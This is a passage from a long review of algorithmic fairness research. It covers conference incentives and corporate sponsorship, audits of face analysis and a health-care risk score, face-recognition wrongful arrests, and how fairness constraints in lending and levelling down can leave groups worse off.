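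There is less evidence on careers. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues describe acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML as a valuable commodity in the evaluation of researchers, but they state this as background and do not test it. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, similarly state that machine learning researchers give less status to building and documenting datasets than to inventing models. Neither team followed people's careers. Some of Laufer's respondents worried that association with FAccT could be risky for junior researchers. If they were right, ambitious computer scientists might do better to avoid all fairness research, including work on metrics.

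### Company money and control over evaluation

Companies have their own reasons to prefer work on metrics, since satisfying a metric often costs them less than withdrawing or redesigning a product. FAccT has depended on their money since it began. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) reports that Google sponsored all of the first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that companies provided 71 per cent of the $365,000 that the conference raised from sponsors in 2022. Sponsorship covered nearly half of its costs. Eighteen of the 72 members of its steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsor it. Seven of those 18 had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, who acknowledges his conflict of interest.

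FAccT gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or committees, and does not let them specify how it spends their contributions. In 2022, its steering committee also voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors. These rules prevent direct interference, but they do not cover the research that companies fund before anyone submits a paper.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes an audit, published by FAccT in 2021, of software from Pymetrics, a company that helped employers screen job applicants. Pymetrics funded the university team that carried out the audit and set its scope, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The auditors found that the software met the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics has advertised its product as "independently audited".

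The paper disclosed these arrangements and stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues' best objection is therefore to the audit's scope. A company that can choose the research question can benefit from the research without falsifying anything. Here, the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and left aside wider questions, such as how employers use the software in disputes over discrimination.

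Young and colleagues also doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. This is a guess, but evidence from medicine makes it reasonable. They cite reviews of clinical trials that found a strong association between company funding and results favourable to the sponsor, even when the trials were rigorous. The tobacco industry funded legitimate research on heredity and cancer, which drew attention away from smoking. No comparable body of evidence exists for computer science. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there is little research on the outcomes of industry involvement in academic conferences in any discipline.

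Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, focus on who decides what counts as success. In principle anyone can publish a benchmark, but a few elite institutions create the most influential ones, and well-funded companies are best placed to turn a high score into sales, reputation and further influence. Other researchers must compete on terms they did not set, or accept the damage to their careers if they refuse. Branford and Kraft list qualitative assessments of harm among the work this system discourages. They do not blame individuals, because the pressure can arise from many decisions that are each easy to defend.

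This is a philosophical argument about existing research. It mostly concerns general benchmarks for language models and fits the older fairness benchmarks less well. The Adult dataset came from census records and the COMPAS dataset from a newsroom. Researchers adopted both because they were free and convenient, so a field can evidently settle on a narrow test without any company wanting it to.

### Whether metric papers crowd out other work

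Laufer and colleagues found that 69 per cent of FAccT's papers dealt with fairness, mostly with unequal outcomes between groups, and 26 per cent with accountability. The accountability papers tended to propose auditing tools or industry standards and largely ignored regulation. Laufer and colleagues conclude that quantitative work on fairness was "displacing discussions about broader AI policy and governance". Their figures show that governance received little attention, but not that fairness papers displaced it.

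The figure of 69 per cent also overstates the amount of benchmark work. At most 35 of the 224 papers, or 16 per cent, used Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the most used datasets. The share that studied metrics is higher, because some papers did so with other data or none. But about a third of all the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, and a tenth were about law.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined 526 papers from the same four years of FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They classed a paper as concrete if it dealt with an existing use of technology or with particular people and their circumstances. They classed it as abstract if it discussed ideas such as fairness and harm without that context, for instance as a mathematical formula or a thought experiment. They also noted which papers mentioned no effect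 of algorithms on people.

| Number of papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 40 | 55 | 70 | 107 |
| Abstract | 57 | 54 | 70 | 73 |
| No mention of effects on people | 59 | 55 | 47 | 52 |

Over the whole period, 71 per cent of the papers either did not mention effects on people or mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Many of those that cited ProPublica's investigation proposed ways to make predictions of reoffending fairer without discussing whether better predictions would help the communities concerned. This supports the complaint that much of the literature had little connection to actual harm.

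The trend, however, is hard to reconcile with crowding out. As the conferences expanded between 2018 and 2021, the number of concrete papers rose by 168 per cent and the number of abstract ones by 28 per cent, so one kind did not need to replace the other. Most of the change in proportions came from AIES, where the concrete share rose from 38 to 64 per cent. At FAccT, the share was 56 per cent in the first year and 54 per cent in the last, with large swings in between.

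These categories do not correspond exactly to the sides in the dispute about metrics. A philosophical thought experiment counts as abstract, while a paper that calculates error rates for a real system and names the groups concerned could count as concrete. The counts also end in 2021. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) could help extend such work. It presents a scheme for sorting statements in abstracts into ten values, including performance, fairness and ethics, and implications for society.

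Researchers' opinions partly support the incentive argument. Laufer's respondents rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for benefit to society, on which three of the other four topics scored higher. If reviewers reward merit as their colleagues understand it, they may accept papers they do not expect to help anyone. One respondent complained that FAccT papers tend "to incrementally improve" technologies instead of asking where they are appropriate. Another complained instead that the conference had become "all about [criticism]". With so few respondents, it is unclear which opinion is more common.

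Critics of metrics have found places to publish. In 2022, FAccT accepted the papers by Laufer, Young and both of Birhane's teams, as well as *CounterFAccTual* (Gansky and Mcdonald, 2022), which argues that FAccT undermines its own organising principles. FAccT also runs a separate programme, CRAFT, that invites proposals from journalists, activists, public authorities and others. However, Young and colleagues say that people harmed by algorithms remain at the margins, and that nobody from a civil rights or activist organisation sat on the executive committee in 2022.

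Critical work has earned citations too. Laufer and colleagues used citation records to divide the literature into clusters. The paper by Selbst and colleagues on the framing trap was the most cited in the cluster on social science, ethics and accountability, and an audit of face-analysis software was the most cited in the computer vision cluster. By 2021, the theme of law, social science and ethics had become one of the most prominent at FAccT.

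Machine learning conferences also accept papers that undermine earlier results. ICLR, another leading conference, published Cruz and Hardt's re-evaluation of fairness algorithms. In 2025, the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks accepted a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. According to Branford and Kraft, the review found that more than half of the benchmarks either used a disputed definition of what they measured or didn't define it.

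These examples refute the strongest version of the incentive argument, that conferences accept only metric improvements. They do not refute a weaker version, that conferences may welcome criticism of metrics but still receive few studies of the people affected by a model's decisions, because such studies take longer and may produce only one paper. Most of the critical papers analyse other papers, datasets or software, which requires no fieldwork. Testing the weaker version would require comparing accepted submissions with rejected ones, or tracking what researchers work on before and after a conference changes its rules.

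### Proposed reforms

Several proposals aim to reduce companies' influence. Young and colleagues want computer scientists to maintain a public register of research funding, modelled on practice in medicine. They would also give far more places at FAccT, perhaps a majority, to advocates and activists, and organise sessions around open disagreement. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes that universities stop counting industry grants in researchers' favour when judging their performance, and that independent reviewers choose which projects companies fund without knowing who proposed them. Of these ideas, the change to performance reviews would affect careers most directly, though it would change who pays for research more than which methods researchers use.

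Barocas and Hildebrandt made 22 recommendations to FAccT, including that no sponsor provide more than 20 per cent of the sponsorship money, that no organisation have more than two people on the steering committee, and that members not vote on sponsors that employ or fund them. They also recommended that registration fees cover the conference's essential costs. In 2022 those costs came to $386,500 and fees brought in $187,000, so fee income would have to double. Higher fees could keep away the students and activists whom other reformers want to attract. Charitable foundations could provide money instead, but many of them get their money from industrial fortunes, and funding the conference may leave less for organisations that work directly with affected people.

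Since 2022, FAccT has asked authors for more detailed disclosures of funding, and members of its executive committee must disclose theirs. In August 2023, the 22 recommendations were still awaiting the steering committee's approval. Disclosure helps readers judge a paper like the Pymetrics audit, but it does not make slow studies of courts or welfare offices easier to carry out.

Changes to peer review could better support such studies. Some of Laufer's respondents suggested that specialists should review papers in their own discipline, so that engineers would not judge ethnographers' work. One respondent objected that this would isolate the disciplines from one another. Respondents also proposed an award for collaborative research, as well as partnerships with practitioners, including the front-line officials who deal with the public. Partnerships seem the most promising of these suggestions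 because they could give researchers access to decisions and outcomes that no public dataset contains.

Wohnig and colleagues want to reform the benchmarks themselves. Their prototype, PeerBench, is meant to work like a supervised exam, with secret questions, identical conditions for every model and regular replacement of old material. This should make it harder for developers to train on the answers or report only their best results. PeerBench would also calculate the same fairness metrics for every model, making scores more trustworthy but no better at detecting harm. If developers and buyers then relied more on the scores, the reform could increase the focus on metrics, which other critics want to reduce.

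## Face analysis and a health-care risk score, two audits that changed products

Defenders of fairness metrics can point to two audits after which companies improved their models. One measured how often commercial software misjudged people's sex from their faces. The other examined a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Few audits of AI systems have led to a redesign, a recall or a new rule, so it is worth studying why these two were effective and what harm remained afterwards.

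### A test set built from parliaments

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. They first checked two existing test sets and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in the first set were darker-skinned women, so a program could mislabel all of them and still be more than 95 per cent accurate on that set.

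They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin at the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of appearances. In the finished set, 46.4 per cent of people had darker skin.

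In the spring of 2017, the three programs misclassified these shares of each group:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and about 1 of the 385 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known this. Separate figures for sex and skin type would not have been enough either, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

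The paper seems to have swapped the labels "positive predictive value" and "true positive rate", which does not affect the finding. It describes its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures make sense only as the share of each group that the software misclassified. For the South African portraits, it gives darker-skinned men a "true positive rate" of 84.2 per cent with Microsoft's program, although the program misclassified none of them.

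Image quality cannot fully explain the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people of every skin type. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not fully explain the gap either, because the training data may also have lacked the facial shapes or hairstyles common among these women.

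### Companies named and not named

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
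| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Overall error at the three named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. They closed most of the gap between groups by making fewer mistakes on the group they served worst, rather than by levelling down. This is easier to do with images than with predictions about a defendant's future.

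The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that publicity mattered, because if the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, their results should have been closer to Microsoft's. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start, and two companies are a small control group. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the portraits, which Buolamwini and Gebru had offered for download. Microsoft, at least, described broader changes to its training data and testing.

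Neither study recorded anyone who had suffered because software got their sex wrong. Such a mistake can be insulting, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature. Buolamwini and Gebru were more worried about police use of face recognition, which identifies people instead of classifying them, but they left that for later research.

### Accuracy gaps in face recognition

Face recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a cut-off. A phone or passport gate makes one comparison, while a police search compares a photograph with a database that may hold millions of faces. A false negative can lock people out of their phones, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

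The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official tests of face recognition algorithms. In 2019, it reported that most of the algorithms it had examined performed differently across demographic groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph, for example on whether the camera underexposes dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

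The software has become much more accurate. In comparisons of police mugshots, the best system in March 2026 missed one true match in 500 at a false positive rate of one in a million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The gaps between groups remain large. In NIST's results of March 2025, the ten best systems produced on average about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The top system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was about one in 50, 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

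Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, gives more recent figures in a June talk, *Face Recognition*. For one algorithm, the false positive rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 when both came from Poland, but about 1 in 1,550 when both came from Ghana. Grother also describes a database search with the cut-off set to produce a false match in 1 of every 500 searches for people not in the database. The actual rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

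The most extreme ratios may be unreliable. NIST has fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups, so the rates for those groups are noisy, and dividing one by another adds more noise. A visa photo filed under the wrong name also looks like a false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his firm sees racial differences by a factor of about 1.5. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but he also sees how customers use the software. NIST uses good photographs, and some evidence suggests that the gaps grow as photo quality falls.

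Some developers have narrowed the gaps considerably since 2018, while others have made no progress or gone backwards. If a new version cuts the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent for men and from 4 to 2 per cent for women, the difference in percentage points halves, but the error rate for women is still twice that for men. The remaining difference may soon be too small to matter for unlocking a phone, but it matters more in a criminal investigation, where errors are much more common.

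### Wrongful arrests and what a smaller gap could prevent

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after face recognition errors in the United States. By June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen. The true number is probably higher, since a case becomes known only if somebody discovers that face recognition led to the arrest. For scale, New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it.

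Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Facial recognition software had flagged him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no good evidence to support the match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reported that she was suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

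A smaller accuracy gap would help most where software raises alerts automatically and staff act on them. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers, expelled some, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

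In Grother's example, if such a store scanned 1,300 East Asian women who were not on its watch list, the system would wrongly flag about 81 of them, compared with one of 1,300 Eastern European men. Better software that reduced the women's rate to the men's would spare about 80 women an accusation.

But Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one visit in 1,000 for every group, and stores using it had 300,000 visits from non-white shoppers and 100,000 from white shoppers. Non-white shoppers would still face 300 false accusations and white shoppers 100. The chain also used poor photographs and trained its staff badly, and better software would not have corrected either problem.

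Error rates also depend on the confidence cut-off for declaring a match. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, with a disproportionate number of errors for people of colour. Amazon answered that the testers had used the default cut-off of 80 per cent instead of the 99 per cent it recommended for police work. It added that a database containing mostly people of colour would produce more false matches for them. Both are fair points about the test, but a police department can also leave the default unchanged, and its mugshot database may be just as unbalanced.

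Many police searches use no similarity cut-off, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. Grother points out that if the person in the photograph is not in the database, such a search gives a false lead 100 per cent of the time. The false positive rate is then the same for every group, so the system would satisfy that fairness metric even though every person it suggested was the wrong one.

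Whether someone on the candidate list goes to jail depends on the officers who review it. People are poor at comparing strangers' faces, and the best algorithms do better than most people, so an officer's agreement that a candidate looks similar adds little evidence. Very low-resolution pictures make this worse, because algorithms can give high similarity scores to photographs of different people.

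In most of these cases, ordinary detective work would have cleared the suspect. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, but he later showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His complaint alleges that a detective relied on a face match alone, although department policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed and, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

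Algorithmic bias may still partly explain why most of the known victims are Black. Higher false positive rates would produce that pattern, but so would more searches for Black suspects or more Black faces in mugshot databases, and a dozen cases are too few to tell these causes apart. Reducing the gap in false positive rates would probably prevent some bad leads. A rule requiring officers to find independent evidence before an arrest would protect people whatever caused the bad lead. That includes people like Lipps, who does not belong to the racial groups for whom the software is known to perform worst. Osorio's case suggests that such a rule also needs enforcement.

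More accurate software can produce more mistakes in total if more agencies adopt it. If the error rate halves but police run three times as many searches, the number of false matches rises by 50%.

### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use a risk score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per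 cent.

The score used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit that checked only calibration. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because the health system spent less on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, annual care cost about $1,800 less for Black patients. Some had less access to care, and some probably received less treatment when they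 did see a doctor. Because the model was trained on these costs, it scored patients with unmet needs as if they were healthier.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many people this affected by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

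The simulation required knowing each patient's race, but a change of target variable does not. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and the last predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest:

| Target variable | Black share of those selected | Share of all chronic illnesses found in those selected | Share of all costs found in those selected |
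|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

The model that predicted illness would give Black patients 267 of every 1,000 places, compared with 141 under the model that predicted total costs. The third column is better evidence of improvement, because a quota could also have raised Black patients' share. It shows that the illness model found sicker people, which was the purpose of the programme. That model was worse at finding expensive patients, so an insurer that mainly wanted to save money might reasonably have preferred the original target.

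The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which the paper does not name but journalists identified as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth asking it to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum replied that the cost prediction was only one of several pieces of information meant to guide the choice of patients.

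The paper presents the 84 per cent as the result of an experiment. The researchers and the company then planned further work on the product, but the paper does not report how many hospitals switched to a revised score or how many more Black patients received help.

### Later evidence and rules on health scores

Choosing patients more fairly for such a programme helps them only if the programme works. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) reported a randomised trial of a well-known one in Camden, New Jersey. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of patients in the programme had been readmitted, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. Other programmes may do better, and readmission is only one measure of health. Even with a better score, Black patients who are not selected still receive less care than equally sick white patients.

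In a systematic review for *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Siddique and colleagues (2024) found that some health algorithms reduced racial disparities, some worsened them and some had no clear effect. Of the 63 studies, only one was a randomised trial, and 51 were modelling exercises that, like the paper on the hospital score, estimated an algorithm's effects without following patients.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that prohibited health providers and insurers receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The hospital score did use age and sex, but its racial bias came from its target variable, which a review of its inputs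 could easily miss.

### Metrics as diagnostics

Both audits used fairness metrics as diagnostics, treating a gap between groups as a reason to look for its cause. Abebe and colleagues favour this use, as do Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in their textbook. Neither audit set an acceptable level of disparity, and each led companies to change how they built their models.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the researchers who proved the incompatibility theorem for scores, explains that the theorem rules out using one standard set of such tests for every model. Nearly every real model will fail at least one reasonable test, so developers learn little from a failure alone. Someone has to judge which failures matter for the decision at hand.

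Whether the hospital score passed a fairness test depended on the choice of outcome. It passed when the test compared the costs of Black and white patients with the same score, and failed when the test compared how ill they were. The illness test was more useful because the programme existed to help sick people, and a sick patient it overlooked missed that help. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a free software package for computing fairness metrics, gives the cost of care as an example of a common but debatable measure of patient benefit. It also defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people, whatever the cause.

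The line between using a metric to diagnose a problem and using it as a constraint is less clear in practice than in theory. Once the manufacturer knew the amount of excess illness among Black patients, it used that number to measure its success. This seems reasonable, because the number closely reflected the harm and the company reduced it by predicting something more relevant. Adjusting the scores until the number reached zero, without checking whether the programme was finding the sickest patients, would have been less reasonable.

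For an audit to lead to change, somebody must also have a reason to act on it. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had reputations to protect and could improve their software by retraining it. The maker of the hospital score had customers who wanted to find sick patients, so the injustice the audit exposed was also a fault in the product. A police department has weaker reasons to act on NIST's figures, since the person in jail suffers most of the harm from a wrongful arrest. Lawsuits like those of Osorio and Lipps could change that by making cities pay for arrests that an officer could have avoided by calling the bank.

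## Smaller gaps without better outcomes in a lending model and Meta's housing advertisements

The companies named in *Gender Shades* narrowed the gap between groups mainly by making fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. An organisation can also close a gap without helping anyone. A bank can equalise its approval rates by making loans that borrowers cannot repay, which harms them after the bank has met the metric. An advertising platform can balance an audience by showing an advertisement to fewer people, which immediately denies opportunities to those who no longer see it. Researchers have modelled the lending problem using real credit scores and tested the advertising system that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built to settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination.

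### When another loan helps the borrower

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how a disadvantaged group's credit scores change after a bank adopts a fairness constraint. In the model, borrowers who repay gain points, those who default lose points, and applicants whom the bank refuses keep the same score on average.

Let ρ be the probability that a borrower repays. In their main calculation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so

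expected change = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is greater than 150/225, or two-thirds. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, and one with a 50 per cent chance loses 37.5. In general, the break-even probability is the points lost in a default divided by the sum of that loss and the points gained by repaying.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers who are more than 80 per cent likely to repay. If a default costs ten times as much, the figure is about 91 per cent. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse some people whom a loan would probably have helped, but it will not lend to anyone whose score it expects to fall. Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit cannot lower a group's average score when the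 bank's break-even point is stricter than the borrowers'.

A fairness constraint can help by making the bank lend to more of the people between the two break-even points. It can also push the bank too far. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, and the bank approves them in order of how likely they are to repay:

| People approved | Chance of repayment among the last 20 approved | Average change for those 20 | Average change across all 100 |
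|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 points | +10.5 points |
| 40 | 75% | +18.75 points | +14.25 points |
| 60 | 55% | −26.25 points | +9 points |
| 80 | 40% | −60 points | −3 points |

Without a constraint, a profit-seeking bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would approve only the first 20 people. Approving 40 would be better for the group. With 60 approvals, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would with 20, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". With 80, the average score falls, which they call "active harm". If the bank approves 80 per cent of the other group, only 80 approvals would satisfy demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates.

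### Which constraints lowered Black borrowers' scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, and assumed that the bank's customers were 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent non-Hispanic white. To estimate how likely people with each score were to repay, they used records of who had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months.

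They compared three lending policies. The first only maximised profit. The second maximised profit while approving the same share of each group. The third equalised the true positive rates, so it approved the same share of the people in each group who would repay. This is the part of equalized odds that concerns people with the positive outcome.

When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of Black borrowers, while requiring equal true positive rates raised it about as much as maximising profit did. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the policies lowered the average, even with the additional loans that demographic parity required.

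The size of the groups helps explain the decline. Under demographic parity, the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, and it chooses the rate that earns it the most. It has about 4.6 white customers for every Black one, so it will raise the rate as long as its loss on the next Black borrower is no more than 4.6 times its profit on the next white borrower. The shared rate therefore tends to be near the most profitable rate for white customers, even if many of the additional Black borrowers will default.

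Equal true positive rates do not always protect the disadvantaged group either. Suppose its members' finances are very unequal, and a profit-maximising bank approves 90 per cent of those who would repay, compared with 70 per cent in the majority group. To equalise the two rates, the bank may refuse some creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the group's overall approval rate is lower than the majority's. They also found cases in which demographic parity helped a group while equal true positive rates harmed it, and cases of the reverse. A regulator therefore needs to know how the scores are distributed and how a loan affects the borrower to choose the safer metric.

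Liu and colleagues calculated the decline for Black borrowers; no bank lent money under these rules. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, a loan would help anyone more likely than not to repay. If it lowered the score by 300, borrowers would need an 80 per cent chance of repaying to avoid an expected loss. The less cautious bank already requires that chance, so every additional loan would lower the borrower's score on average.

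The model also covers only one round of lending and measures only changes in the average credit score. It leaves out the direct harm of being refused a loan, although someone who cannot get a car loan may have to turn down a job. Including that harm would make additional approvals look better, while including debt collection and repossession would make them look worse, since a lower credit score captures only part of the harm a default causes.

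Liu and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints are beneficial in a wider range of cases when the bank underestimates how likely Black applicants are to repay. A bank that makes this mistake sets the cutoff score for these applicants too high. Applicants it gives a 60 per cent chance of repaying might really have a 75 per cent chance, in which case a rule requiring more approvals would raise their credit scores on average.

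They also suggest replacing the constraint with a direct goal: the bank would choose the approvals that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, as long as its profit did not fall by more than a fixed amount. In the example, it would approve 40 people if the profit limit allowed. This policy does not refer to the other group, so it cannot harm borrowers merely to match an approval rate. But it needs a reliable forecast of how loans change people's finances, which is much harder for a lender to produce than a count of approvals.

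### How levelling down satisfies a metric

In the lending model, a constraint did damage by giving a group too much of something risky. Levelling down takes a benefit away from the better-off group and gives nothing to the other. Suppose a screening program looks for cancer in two groups, each with 100 patients who have the disease:

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap | Total missed |
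|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Program made worse for group A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Program made better for both groups | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

The second program has equal false negative rates, but it misses 20 more cancers than the original and helps nobody in group B. The last program has unequal rates but misses half as many cancers in each group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness measures in current use cause levelling down. Some bring the better-off group down to the level of the worst-off, and others leave every group worse off. Mittelstadt and his co-authors attribute this to researchers measuring fairness only by how performance or outcomes are distributed between groups, so that developers can correct unfairness only by changing the distribution. They call this "strict egalitarianism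 by default", because researchers treat equality as the whole goal without arguing for it. Most of these researchers say they want to improve life for disadvantaged groups, which levelling down does not do.

A method that changes the decision thresholds for both groups can make predictions less accurate for both. In the first section's example, demographic parity introduced errors in both groups even though the risk score was perfect. The same can happen with less accurate models. If a developer has already chosen the most accurate threshold for each group, moving a group's threshold cannot make its predictions more accurate and will usually make them less accurate.

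Levelling down is not inevitable. Better data or a better model can reduce errors in both groups, as happened with face analysis. Some methods only shift losses from one group to another, as in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. How often fairness methods leave everyone worse off depends on the data, the method and the starting model.

Levelling down can sometimes be justified. A hospital might reasonably withdraw a program that works for only one group if doctors' reliance on it endangers everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that researchers do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to make such a case. They propose a harm-based approach that would aim to improve people's opportunities. In the screening example, this could mean limiting the share of cancers that a program may miss in any group. With a limit of 15 per cent, only the last program in the table would pass.

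### Why a smaller gap need not repair an injustice

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) explain why a smaller gap is easily mistaken for progress. They compare research on fairness metrics to "ideal theory" in political philosophy, which starts by describing a perfectly just society. A researcher using this approach assumes that some statistic would be equal in a just society, measures how unequal it is now, and adjusts a model to reduce the difference. Fazelpour and Lipton object that this ignores how the difference arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and how the adjustment will affect people.

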